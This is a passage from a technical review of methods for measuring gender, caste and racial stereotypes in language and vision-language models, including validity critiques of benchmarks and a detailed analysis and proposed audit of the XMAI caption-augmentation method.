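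*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEST, a set of 3,565 first-person sentences such as "I am emotional". Instead of translating American material, the researchers defined 16 stereotypes about men and women with advice from gender researchers, and professional translators wrote sentences for each. In English, such a sentence does not reveal the speaker's gender, so the test adds a blank for the speaker, as in '___ said, "I am emotional"'. In Slovak, the adjective is gendered, so the model must choose between "Som emotívny" (a man speaking) and "Som emotívna" (a woman speaking).

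For each sentence they divided the probability of the male word by that of the female word. They took geometric means of these ratios, $q_m$ for sentences with male stereotypes and $q_f$ for those with female ones, and compared them:

$$g_s = \frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

A value of 1 indicates that the stereotype makes no difference. Both means contain the same general lean towards male words, so dividing one by the other largely cancels it, which is the correction Kurita and colleagues sought.

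All 11 English masked models scored above 1, with an average ratio of 1.14 for male stereotypes and 1.00 for female ones. In nine Slavic languages, five multilingual models averaged 1.47 for male stereotypes and 1.20 for female ones. The strongest female associations were with beauty and neatness, and the strongest male ones were with leadership and professionalism. These traits are closer than occupations to the words a program might add to a caption.

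Pikuliak and colleagues also found that a sentence's topic may affect the models more than its meaning does. They picked out 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but mention children, partners or family. In English the average ratio for these was 0.98, about the same as for female stereotypes. In caption augmentation, a child in the picture could therefore be enough to shift BERT towards words it associates with women.

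Multilingual BERT (mBERT) stood out for its low score in English and its scores in the Slavic languages, which sometimes fell below 1. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained only on Wikipedia. It also scored just 52.4% on the Dutch pairs. However, a model can look neutral because it processes the text too poorly to favor either option.

### When 50% means ignorance

A model that doesn't know a language will score sentences without regard to their meaning, so it will choose the stereotyped one about half the time. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. It uses 313 minimal pairs about groups in the Indian state of Goa, written in English and in Konkani, the local language. In one pair, one sentence says that many Chardo own ancestral houses and the other says the same of many Gaudas; both are caste groups in Goa. As in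 StereoSet, each pair has a nonsense version to test the model's language skill.

| Model | Stereotype score, English | Stereotype score, Konkani | Language score, Konkani |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.4% | 50.5% | 43.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 61.0% | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 62.3% | 50.2% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 62.3% | 49.2% | 91.4% |

In Konkani, all five models had stereotype scores close to neutral. For mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, these scores are uninformative, because the language scores show that the two models could not distinguish sense from nonsense. Even in English, mBERT had the lowest language score of the five (76.4%), which may help to explain why it looks so neutral in other tests.

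IndicBERT-v2's result is harder to explain, because the model recognises sensible Konkani sentences very well and still scores 49.2%. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that it has learned the language but lacks information about the people. In English, its stereotype score was 20 points higher for groups known all over India, such as Hindus and Catholics, than for groups known mainly in Goa, such as the Tarvottis, a seafaring group. For MuRIL, the difference was 16 points.

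A lack of associations with Goan groups cannot fully explain the neutral average, however. In Konkani, IndicBERT-v2 chose the stereotype in 65.5% of the pairs about occupations and 33.3% of the pairs about language communities. MuRIL showed the opposite pattern, with 34.5% and 69.7%. All four figures differ significantly from 50%. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since five models and eight categories make 40 comparisons, but a model without associations should usually be near 50% in every category. Part of the neutral average therefore seems to come from opposite biases that cancel out.

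Category scores can reveal this kind of cancelling, and a language score can reveal a model that cannot interpret the sentences. Neither can distinguish a model trained on no text about the Tarvottis from one trained on balanced descriptions of them. A simple factual test might, such as checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the word "ship" in a sentence about a Tarvotti than in the same sentence about a baker.

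## Studies of whether the bias tests are valid

A stereotype score well above 50% can mislead, as can a score near 50%. For example, the test sentences that produced the high score may have little to do with stereotypes. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, looked for such problems in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests of pronouns.

### Faults in the test sentences

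One StereoSet item meant to test for racial stereotypes begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. The model then has to choose whether the next sentence describes an exchange student who starred in art shows and plays or one who starred in the football team. Norwegians are not a race, the opening remark is about salmon and not people, and neither option mentions Norwegians.

Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults and checked 100 randomly chosen items from each dataset:

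| Test | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill in the blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, follow-up sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

Better proofreading would therefore rescue few items. In CrowS-Pairs, crowd workers replaced "poor" with "white" 18 times, which compares an income with a race.

The standard is strict, however, and an item that fails it can still be informative. The CrowS-Pairs sentences about John and Shaniqua fail because they use first names to stand for racial groups and because swapping the names also changes the person's gender. A model's preference for one sentence could still reflect a stereotype, but it would be unclear whether the stereotype was about race or gender.

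The faults can also push a score in different directions, so a score of 60% could be too high or too low. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence using "rich" instead of "poor". A model that has learned English well will score the "poor" version higher, and the test presumably counts that as a stereotype. Items like this make better language models look more biased. Items like the salmon one probably produce near-random choices, which pull the score towards 50%.

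Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, repaired the gender items in both datasets. Their annotator rewrote every item as a gender swap without knowing which dataset it came from. For example, a StereoSet item about a mother who was "nurturing" or "masculine" became two pairs, one comparing a nurturing mother with a nurturing father and the other comparing a masculine father with a masculine mother. The repaired set has 410 pairs, down from 462.

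They then tested about 20 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, many of them modified to reduce bias, to see whether the two datasets ranked the models similarly. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.33 before the repair and 0.45 after it. With so few models, chance could easily explain that increase. The correlation reached 0.67 when they also gave equal weight to four kinds of stereotype: personality, attitudes, roles and behaviour, and appearance. Before this weighting, roles and behaviour made up 53.5% of the CrowS-Pairs items but 22.0% of the StereoSet ones.

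The choice of topics therefore seems to matter at least as much as the faults. Before the reweighting, one ALBERT model scored 50.3% on CrowS-Pairs and 62.2% on StereoSet. A developer who used only CrowS-Pairs would have called it neutral. But agreement between two tests does not prove that either is right, since they can share a flaw.

### Comparing two pairs instead of one

One possible shared flaw is the reliance on a single comparison. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, argue that a test which changes only the group also needs a second pair of sentences with the opposite attribute. For a group $g$ and an attribute $A$, such as "are good at math", they compute

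$$x_g = \frac{\log P(S_A \mid S_g)}{|S_A|}$$

where $S_g$ and $S_A$ are the words for the group and the attribute, and $|S_A|$ is the number of tokens in the attribute. The score is the average log-probability of those tokens when they follow the group's name. The usual test subtracts one group's score from the other's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta:

| | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
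|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The model seems to associate girls more than boys with being good at maths (−0.33) and also with being bad at maths (−0.48). Both phrases simply have a higher probability after "Girls", perhaps because people comment on girls' ability at maths more often.

Stepanova and colleagues remove this shared preference by taking a difference of differences. With $y_g$ as the score for the opposite attribute, $G$ as the stereotyped group and $G_{alt}$ as the other group,

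$$B_{G \times A} = (x_G - x_{G_{alt}}) - (y_G - y_{G_{alt}})$$

For the maths example, this gives $-0.33 - (-0.48) = +0.15$. The positive sign means that the model links boys with being good at maths and girls with being bad at it. This is the familiar stereotype and the reverse of what the first pair suggested.

One study tested nine language models on stereotypes in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. In 17–30% of the stereotypes, a model preferred both an attribute and its opposite for the same group. In these cases, the first comparison in the usual test cannot settle the direction by itself. It can still point in the right direction, so 17–30% is not the test's error rate.

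Positive and negative values of $B_{G \times A}$ cancel when averaged over many stereotypes, so a second score measures only the strength of an association. It starts by turning the two attribute scores into a probability for each group:

$$q_g = \frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g} + e^{y_g}}$$

In the example, $q$ is about 0.53 for boys and 0.49 for girls. The score is the mutual information between group and attribute, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. It runs from 0 to 1, and here it is only about 0.001. (The inputs are averages per token, so the difference between the complete phrases is larger.)

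Both scores still depend on the wording. Stepanova and colleagues split each stereotype's paraphrases into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength once with each half. For the mutual-information score, the two rankings correlated at 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Chinese.

All nine models are generative, meaning they predict each word from the words before it. The result plausibly applies to masked language models too, but this is an inference. CrowS-Pairs also changes only the group, and a general preference for sentences that name disadvantaged groups could explain RoBERTa's uneven results on the test's two kinds of pair. The size of the effect could differ, because a masked model predicts each word from the words on both sides. Adding opposite attributes to the CrowS-Pairs sentences would test whether the result applies to masked models.

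StereoSet instead lacks a comparison between groups. As Blodgett and colleagues point out, comparing a caring mother with a mean one cannot reveal a stereotype that mothers are more caring than fathers. Using four sentences, one for each combination of group and attribute, would supply the missing comparison in either test.

### Predicting bias in later tasks

Developers often train a language model further for a specific task and want to know whether its stereotype score predicts bias in that task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word2vec and fastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. They measured stereotypes by how close male and female words were to words for careers, family and similar topics. They then made the vectors more or less biased, trained a new system on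 each version and measured its errors.

"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" reports no reliable correlation, across hundreds of systems, between bias measured in word vectors and bias in the systems that use them. The clearest link was in working out whom a pronoun refers to, where word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation but fastText showed none. In English hate speech detection, reducing bias in the training text and adjusting the finished vectors produced correlations in opposite directions.

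Part of the problem was that the two measurements used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with vector scores based on the words in the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. The choice of data also mattered in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), where a strong correlation between a model's internal bias score and its bias in a task disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the internal score came from a different dataset.

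In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) surveyed the published measures for BERT and similar models and ran a correlation analysis. They found many of the measures were incompatible and depended heavily on the choice of templates and word lists, and they recommend measuring fairness in the downstream task. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) found no correlation between association bias and empirical fairness across the most widely used models, and argue there is no reason to expect one.

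Correlations cannot show what happens when a developer reduces the bias in a pretrained model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this by reducing the bias in RoBERTa and examining two tasks. The first was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. They used more than 400,000 biographies and, for each occupation, divided the share of women's biographies that the classifier labelled correctly by the share for men's. The second task was to detect toxic comments, where a classifier may wrongly flag harmless mentions of groups such as gay people.

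The scores of the original RoBERTa correlated with bias in the later task, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for comments. But changing RoBERTa before the further training had little effect on the occupation results. When a method that removes gender information from word vectors was applied to RoBERTa, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even a RoBERTa with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), although it was less accurate.

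To find out where the bias came from, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\log \text{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2 \pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

TPB is the women-to-men ratio for model version $m$ and occupation $y$, PRB is the pretrained model's pronoun score on template $s$, and $\pi_y$ is women's share of the task's biographies for $y$. The last two terms account for differences between templates and models. When women's share of an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. A 0.3 drop in the pronoun score, about what the correction had achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio.

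The task's own data therefore mattered most, but balancing it to include equal numbers of women and men in each occupation hardly changed the pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.94). The researchers suggest that the numbers of women and men are only a rough sign of the bias in the data, since balancing them does not change what the biographies say.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task can reduce its bias on later ones. This result may differ from that of Steed and colleagues because the method trains the model on a related task, whereas they mostly altered its word vectors.

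Newer models can make decisions without further training, so their associations can be compared more directly with their decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight of these models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. The models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones. They then scored applicants whose profiles were identical except for the surname. The surname's effect on the score was practically zero for five of the models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the 62-point gap.

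Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the decisions varied little with surname, which left little for the associations to predict. Better evidence comes from several models that had strong associations but did not use them when given relevant facts about each applicant.

BERT's stereotypes may still cause harm in data augmentation. When BERT fills a blank in a caption, it has few relevant facts about the person, and it is used without any further training after the bias tests. The words it adds then become part of the task's training data, where Steed and colleagues found most of the bias.

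### Backgrounds in image tests

Image tests can confuse the model's bias with the dataset's. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict gender from COCO photographs with the people blacked out. Its AUC was 63.4%, compared with 71.9% when the people were visible and 50% for random guessing. A second classifier reached an AUC of 78.0% using only captions in which the researchers had replaced words like "man" and "his" with neutral ones.

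Many image tests use a neutral caption, such as one about a person on a skateboard, to search for matching photographs. For the top $K$ results, Bias@K is

$$\frac{N_{\text{male}} - N_{\text{female}}}{N_{\text{male}} + N_{\text{female}}}$$

averaged over all the captions. A second measure, MaxSkew@K, compares each gender's share of the results with its share of the whole dataset, takes the logarithm of the ratio and keeps the larger value. Smith and colleagues computed both for CLIP, for random choice and for a simple program that matches the words in neutral captions and has no information about gender:

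| | Bias@5 | MaxSkew@25 | MaxSkew@25, equal numbers of men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Word matching | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Random choice gets the worst Bias@5 because the test set has 1,275 photographs of men and 539 of women. The word-matching program scores about the same as CLIP on both measures. If most of the skateboarders in the photographs are men, any program that finds skateboarders will return mostly men. Using equal numbers of men and women lowers the scores only a little.

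To solve this, they made two versions of each photograph, one with a man and one with a woman, against the same background. They cut out the person, edited the cutout using InstructPix2Pix with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman", and pasted the result back. Many of the edits were poor, so they made 16 per photograph and filtered them automatically. The filter used CLIP to find the images most similar to each edited person, and kept the edit only if enough of those images were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. Only 3,973 of the 11,541 photographs had an acceptable version for both genders.

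On the original photographs, five CLIP-type models had MaxSkew@25 scores between 0.23 and 0.29, and a model modified to reduce gender bias had the lowest. On the edited pairs, whose backgrounds match, the scores ranged only from 0.22 to 0.24, and the modified model lost most of its advantage. Smith and colleagues conclude that the bias measured in such models comes largely from the scene.

That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. Matching the backgrounds lowered the standard CLIP model's score only from 0.27 to 0.23. Chance probably explains some of the remainder, since random choice scored 0.14 on balanced photographs. The rest could be a response to the person's gender or to traces left by the editor. The comparison between models is more convincing, because their apparent differences in bias mostly vanished.

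### Descriptions without gender words

A classifier could find clues to gender in the COCO captions even without explicit gender words. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether people also find gender in such language. They collected 316 descriptions of appearance, such as "short hair" and "a chiseled jawline". People in the United States rated how likely someone would be to say each one of a woman, a man or a non-binary person. To discourage direct comparisons, each participant rated any given description for only one of the three. The 304 participants gave 14,706 ratings, and 53% of the descriptions had a significantly stronger association with one gender than the others.

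Not all of these associations are stereotypes, because the question also measures how common people think a feature is, and more men than women have beards. But the result is a problem for tests that treat physical descriptions as neutral. If a model continues a sentence about someone with "a defined waist" with "she", it may be responding to a cue that most readers would also notice.

Wan and colleagues asked 16 language models the same question. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human ratings best, with an average correlation of 0.67, and GPT-OSS-20B matched them worst, with 0.17. The models avoided the ends of the scale, and their ratings matched people's less well for men than for women. Some models also declined to answer, mostly when asked about non-binary people. Models are therefore unreliable for judging whether a description is neutral, and a caption may still convey gender after "woman"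 is replaced with a list of physical features.

### Test items that models write or filter

Researchers increasingly use models to produce test material, which makes large tests practical but can shape the results. *The Missing Minimal Pair* used Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B to write its paraphrases and opposite attributes. Automatic filters removed ungrammatical sentences, paraphrases that strayed too far from the original, and opposites that did not clearly contradict it. Native speakers then checked samples in each language and accepted 91–98% of the paraphrases and 94–98% of the opposites.

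These results are good, but they come only from sentences that passed the filter, so they don't show what it removed. Stepanova and colleagues found that the filter handled idioms poorly, such as a paraphrase of "Blondes are dumb" that used "not the sharpest tools in the shed". If people often express a stereotype through idioms, the test will miss part of it. The generated opposites can also be too strong. One opposite of "Sleeping kids are cute" used "are hideous", which changes the strength of the judgement as well as its direction.

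The risk is greater when the same model, or a closely related one, is used to filter the items and is also tested on them. Smith and colleagues used CLIP to filter the edited images and check the gender of the people in them, and CLIP was also one of the models they tested. CLIP identified the intended gender in 95.5% of the filtered images and 93.6% of the original photographs. This small difference suggests that the filter disproportionately kept people who look typical of their gender. A model may mislabel a woman with short hair and overalls, which makes the filter more likely to remove her.

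Human-written items also depend on their source. In the study by Wan and colleagues, 170 descriptions came from language models, 96 from novels and 50 from participants who had looked at pictures of faces. In the participants' descriptions, a strong association with women usually meant a weak one with men (a correlation of −0.61), while in those from novels the correlation was positive (0.27). The participants had just rated how much each face looked like a woman, a man or a non-binary person, which may have drawn their attention to gendered features.

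Using several sources reveals this kind of dependence. Researchers could also filter items with a model unrelated to the ones they are testing, and ask people to check some of the rejected items as well as the accepted ones.

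## A reported case of stereotypes in augmented captions

XMAI, Ramshetty and colleagues' program for inserting descriptive words into captions, also relies on models to produce its test items. It combines a bottom-up attention detector with BERT, and it chooses the words using CLIP, which is also one of the models it tests. Its developers reported that both the detector and BERT had brought stereotypes into their captions.

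The researchers wanted to know whether models can handle more specific text. In their example, someone searching for a photograph of a driver with a car might specify that the driver is male and the car is red. A good search model should then find the right photograph at least as easily as it would without those details. One of the two added words is a gender label.

### How XMAI chooses a word

XMAI alters a caption in five steps:

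1. The detector finds the objects in the image and gives each one an attribute.
2. XMAI puts a blank before each noun in the caption that names one of these objects. If there is no exact match, it accepts a noun whose word vector is close enough to that of an object's name (a cosine similarity above 0.7).
3. BERT proposes its three likeliest words for the blank, leaving out very common words such as "the" and any word that already appears within three places of the blank.
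4. XMAI measures how similar each of the three words is to the detected attribute, again using word vectors.
5. It tries each word in the caption and uses CLIP to measure how far the new caption is from the image.

XMAI then scales each of the three measurements so that its values for the three words add up to one. This gives every word $w_i$ a BERT probability $p_i$, an attribute similarity $s_i$ and a CLIP distance $d_i$, which it combines into a score:

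$$S_{w_i} = \lambda_1 p_i + \lambda_2 s_i + \lambda_3 d_i$$

The weights in the main experiments were $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 5$ and $\lambda_3 = 5$. XMAI inserts the word with the highest score into the caption. Since a larger $d_i$ raises the score, this tends to select words that make the caption a worse match for the image, as measured by CLIP. XMAI fills the blanks in order, so a stereotyped word in the first blank becomes part of the context that BERT uses for the next.

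Suppose the caption is "a woman repairing a bicycle" and the detector has given the woman the attribute "smiling". All the numbers in this example are invented:

| BERT's word | $p$ | $s$ | $d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| young | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.330 | 3.650 |
| pretty | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.335 | 4.475 |
| old | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.335 | 2.875 |

XMAI inserts "pretty", although the detector did not report it and BERT gave "young" a higher probability. Even if BERT had given "young" 0.70 and "pretty" 0.10, "pretty" would have scored higher, 4.275 to 3.850. BERT's probabilities can decide between candidates with close scores, but BERT mainly affects the result by choosing the three candidates. If its candidates for "a man repairing a bicycle" were "young", "old" and "tall", XMAI could not insert "pretty", whatever the man looked like and whatever the detector reported.

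### Results

The retrieval test used 25,010 captions from COCO's 2017 validation set. CLIP ranked the photographs by their similarity to each caption, and the researchers calculated the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct photograph for caption $i$. The MRR is 1 if the correct photograph always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

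The other test was cross-modal entailment, in which a model decides whether a photograph makes a sentence true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the question open (neutral). The researchers tested METER, a model that combines CLIP's image encoder with RoBERTa, on 17,859 pairs of photographs and sentences. They also ran both tests with four methods that alter text without using the image. Among these, EDA randomly deletes, swaps and inserts words and substitutes synonyms, CheckList changes names, places and numbers, and CLARE uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words.

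| Text | Retrieval MRR | Entailment $F_1$ | New words per COCO caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.632 | 0.791 | none |
| Random deletion | 0.581 | 0.740 | 0.00 |
| EDA | 0.570 | 0.718 | 0.68 |
| CheckList | 0.630 | 0.790 | 0.08 |
| CLARE | 0.567 | 0.618 | 0.98 |
| XMAI | 0.536 | 0.625 | 1.66 |

XMAI reduced the retrieval score by about 15% and the entailment score by about 21%. It had the largest effect on retrieval, but it also added the most words, so its individual insertions may be no more damaging than CLARE's.

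Ramshetty and colleagues varied the weights in further retrieval tests. With only the CLIP term, the MRR was 0.499. When they reversed that term, so that XMAI chose the word with the highest CLIP similarity to the image, the MRR was 0.672, higher than with the original captions. Both versions chose from BERT's top three words. BERT's suggestions therefore often include a word that helps CLIP retrieve the photograph, and much of the drop in MRR occurs because XMAI chooses a different one.

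The attribute term made much less difference. The MRR was 0.593 when XMAI chose the word most similar to the detected attribute and 0.588 when it chose the least similar. If this step reliably kept the insertions relevant to the image, as intended, the first figure should be clearly higher. One possible reason is that opposites such as "young" and "old" often have similar word vectors, because they occur in similar sentences. A detector that correctly reports "old" might then do little to keep "young" out of the caption.

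The captions became harder for CLIP when BERT supplied ten candidate words instead of three. The MRR fell to 0.476, and the captions became less similar to the images. This is more evidence that BERT's shortlist limits what XMAI can insert.

The published formula does not seem to explain how much influence CLIP had. The average similarity between caption and image was 0.277 with the CLIP term alone and 0.301 with that term reversed, so the distances were 0.723 and 0.699. When three such distances are scaled to add up to one, a gap of this size becomes about 0.01, which contributes only 0.06 points at a weight of 5. Yet the MRR fell from 0.593 with the attribute term alone to 0.536 with all three terms, and only the CLIP term favours poor matches. The code may scale the distances differently from the paper, so anyone auditing XMAI should run the code rather than rely on the formula.

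### The human ratings and the disclosure

Ramshetty and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate 50 altered and 50 unaltered captions from 1 to 5. The altered captions averaged 4.07 and the unaltered ones 4.12, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 100 examples, most workers preferred XMAI's caption in 63% and CLARE's in 26%.

The workers rated a caption's quality after seeing five reference examples. Nobody asked them whether the caption contained a stereotype, and "a pretty woman repairing a bicycle" is fluent. Workers who shared the stereotype might not notice it, as happened with some of the people who described the Flickr30K photographs.

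The sample was also too small to rule out a modest number of false insertions. If the published spreads (0.33 and 0.37) are standard deviations across captions, the true average for altered captions could be about 0.2 points lower than for the originals. If one altered caption in eight lost a full point because of a false word, the average would fall by only 0.125, which this test could easily miss.

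Ramshetty and colleagues write in their limitations section that some detected attributes and BERT predictions "reflect stereotypical associations", and that these shortcomings affect their captions "to some extent". They give no examples of stereotyped words, no count and no breakdown by social group. They did not train a model on the altered captions, so the paper provides no evidence that the stereotypes spread beyond the captions. They hoped to study such training later.

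The researchers support their statement better for BERT than for the detector. They cite Kaneko and Bollegala, who tested the same cased version of BERT that XMAI uses. For images, they cite Li and Xu, who studied other classifiers. The claim about the detector is therefore based mostly on what the researchers noticed in their own data. It is believable, since they had little to gain by reporting it, but "some" could mean 1% of the words about people or 30%.

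They also argue that wrongly detected objects have no effect, because XMAI uses only objects that the caption mentions. If the detector reports a dog that is not there, XMAI ignores it as long as the caption does not mention a dog. This argument does not cover wrong attributes. If the caption mentions a woman and the detector finds her but wrongly calls her "young", the noun matches and the error can influence the inserted word.

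The argument is not quite right for objects either. XMAI accepts similar nouns as well as exact matches, so if the detector mistakes a woman for a man, she might still match "person" in the caption, with attributes that the detector predicted partly from the name "man". A photograph may also contain several women when the caption mentions only one, and the noun alone does not show which woman's attributes XMAI should use.

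### What a lower score can mean

Ramshetty and colleagues did not measure how stereotyped insertions affect the test results, so we can only infer the likely effects from how the tests work. The retrieval test is based on the assumption that a more specific query should never rank the right photograph lower, which is reasonable if the added detail is true. But if XMAI inserts "young" before "woman" and the photograph shows a woman in her seventies, a good search model should rank the photograph lower, and the test would count this correct response as a weakness.

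The entailment test has a similar problem with words that a photograph cannot confirm. The researchers' stated rule is that adding information from the image should not turn an entailment into a contradiction. The $F_1$ score is stricter because it also counts a change from entailment to neutral as an error. If a sentence about a woman becomes one about a "friendly" woman, "neutral" may be the best answer, but it would lower METER's $F_1$ score.

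A stereotyped insertion could also make a biased model look more robust than an unbiased one. Suppose two search models receive the query "a pretty woman repairing a bicycle", where "pretty" is the inserted word. One model associates "pretty" with women in general, so the insertion hardly changes how it ranks the matching photograph. The other ranks the photograph lower because nothing in the image supports the word. The first model gets the better robustness score because of its bias.

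XMAI's CLIP term might reduce this problem. If CLIP associates "pretty" with women, adding the word could bring the caption closer to a photograph of a woman, which lowers the word's score. The term would then work against stereotypes that CLIP shares with BERT, while still favouring other words that fit the image badly. The overall scores do not show which effect is larger.

Comparisons between groups could also be misleading. If XMAI adds more false words to captions about women than to captions about men, CLIP's score will probably fall further for women. A developer might conclude that CLIP handles detailed queries about women badly, when the false words caused the larger drop.

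There is good evidence that automatically altered text needs checking. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of sentences altered to fool language models, filtered out more than 85% of the examples from most of the methods it tried. It reports that many altered sentences changed meaning or were too ambiguous for annotators to agree on. But the filters removed around 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool other models, so the share of bad sentences was lower than 85%. Those methods also mostly work without an image, so the figure does not apply directly to XMAI.

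A different design avoids some of the ambiguity by making the altered caption deliberately false. In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025) had language models write captions that conflict with the image, and checked whether CLIP scored them as a better match for the image than the originals. A deception counted only if several text models classified the new caption as not implied by the original. These classifications matched GPT-4's on more than 93% of 1,000 samples.

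The same check would not work for XMAI, because "a woman" does not imply "a young woman". A text model would be as likely to reject a true insertion as a false one, so someone has to check the caption against the photograph.

Newer methods can give the image directly to the model that writes the text. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) gives a model an image and a question, with instructions to add a visual attribute without changing the answer. The suggested attributes include size, colour and "visual state", with examples such as "old" and "dirty". Access to the image should prevent some false insertions, but the model may still mention different details for different groups.

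False words are also a concern for methods such as FuseCap, which add detector output to training captions.

### An audit of the inserted words

Much of the material for an audit already exists. The code page *XMAI for Multimodal Robustness* (Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar, 2023) provides the program and the objects and attributes that the detector found in COCO's 2017 validation set. An auditor could use these to recreate the altered captions and list every word that XMAI inserted before a noun for a person.

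The auditor would next link each person to a group. The 2021 audit of COCO by Zhao and colleagues provides labels of perceived gender and skin tone, though skin tone is only a rough substitute for perceived race. XMAI altered 1,360 of the images with skin-tone labels. If these images have the same mix as the larger collection, about 130 of them show darker-skinned people, and fewer than 30 show darker-skinned women. That is too few to estimate reliable rates for individual words, so the auditor would need to label more images or run XMAI on other photographs.

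The labels also leave out some of the most informative cases. Zhao and colleagues found that workers disagreed about gender most often for children, people with obscured faces and people whose features contradict stereotypes, such as women with short hair. An audit restricted to clear labels would include few of these people, even though a detector that relies on stereotypes may be especially likely to mislabel them. The audit should report them as a separate group.

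For each group $g$ and word $w$, the auditor would calculate an insertion rate $r$ and an unsupported rate $u$:

$$r_g(w) = \frac{\text{insertions of } w \text{ for people in } g}{\text{mentions of people in } g}$$

$$u_g(w) = \frac{\text{insertions of } w \text{ that the image does not support}}{\text{mentions of people in } g}$$

Suppose XMAI inserted "young" for 30% of the women mentioned and 15% of the men. If the unsupported rate were 2% for both, most of the gap would come from the people in the photographs. If it were 14% for women and 2% for men, most of the gap would come from XMAI. The auditor should also check how often XMAI inserts "young" for people who do look young, because a program can insert the word accurately and still do so mainly for women.

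Human labels already exist for part of this check. For *Open-vocabulary Attribute Detection*, Bravo, Mittal and colleagues labelled 14,300 objects in 2,000 images from the same COCO set. Annotators could mark each object positive, negative or unknown for each of 117 attributes. If an inserted word is on that list, the auditor could look it up. But Bravo and colleagues left out attributes that cannot be seen, such as "thirsty", so words for character or mood would need new human judgements. The judges should be able to answer "cannot tell", and should not know which words XMAI inserted.

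Differences in the photographs could still affect the insertion rates. To compare skin tones, Zhao and colleagues covered the people in each image and used a model to pair images with similar backgrounds. They kept the closest 40% of the pairs (876 images). A classifier could then no longer distinguish the two groups by background, but it still could to some extent from the words in the human captions (an AUC of 61.8%). BERT uses those captions to fill the blanks, so matching the images would not be enough to isolate XMAI's contribution.

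The auditor could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Replacing "woman" with "man" in the caption, with the image and detected attributes fixed, would show how the group word changes BERT's shortlist. Replacing the detected attributes with human labels would show how much the detector contributes. Running XMAI without the CLIP term would show whether the preference for poor matches adds stereotyped words or removes them.

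The audit should also measure how varied the insertions are. Ahn and colleagues found that methods that ignore variety tend to reuse a few words, including "man", "woman" and "vintage". XMAI also searches for words that CLIP handles badly, and it has no rule against reusing the same word in thousands of captions. A few adjectives could therefore account for most of its insertions about people.

Finally, the auditor should recalculate the MRR using only captions in which people have confirmed every inserted word. If the MRR stays near 0.536, CLIP has trouble with accurate detail. If it returns to about 0.632, the original drop came mostly from false or unsupported words.

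## Training experiments with generated text

XMAI's developers left open whether a model trained on their captions would learn the stereotypes in them. Other researchers have tested this for text, but nearly always with whole passages from generative models instead of single words from BERT.

### Training on words from BERT

Wu and colleagues gave BERT each example's label in place of the input that normally marks whether a word belongs to the first or second sentence. They trained this version to fill blanks in the labelled data, then picked sentences, hid one or two words at random in each and had the model fill the gaps. They trained the classifier on the old and new sentences together. Kobayashi instead drew new words throughout the classifier's training, so one sentence could appear in many versions.

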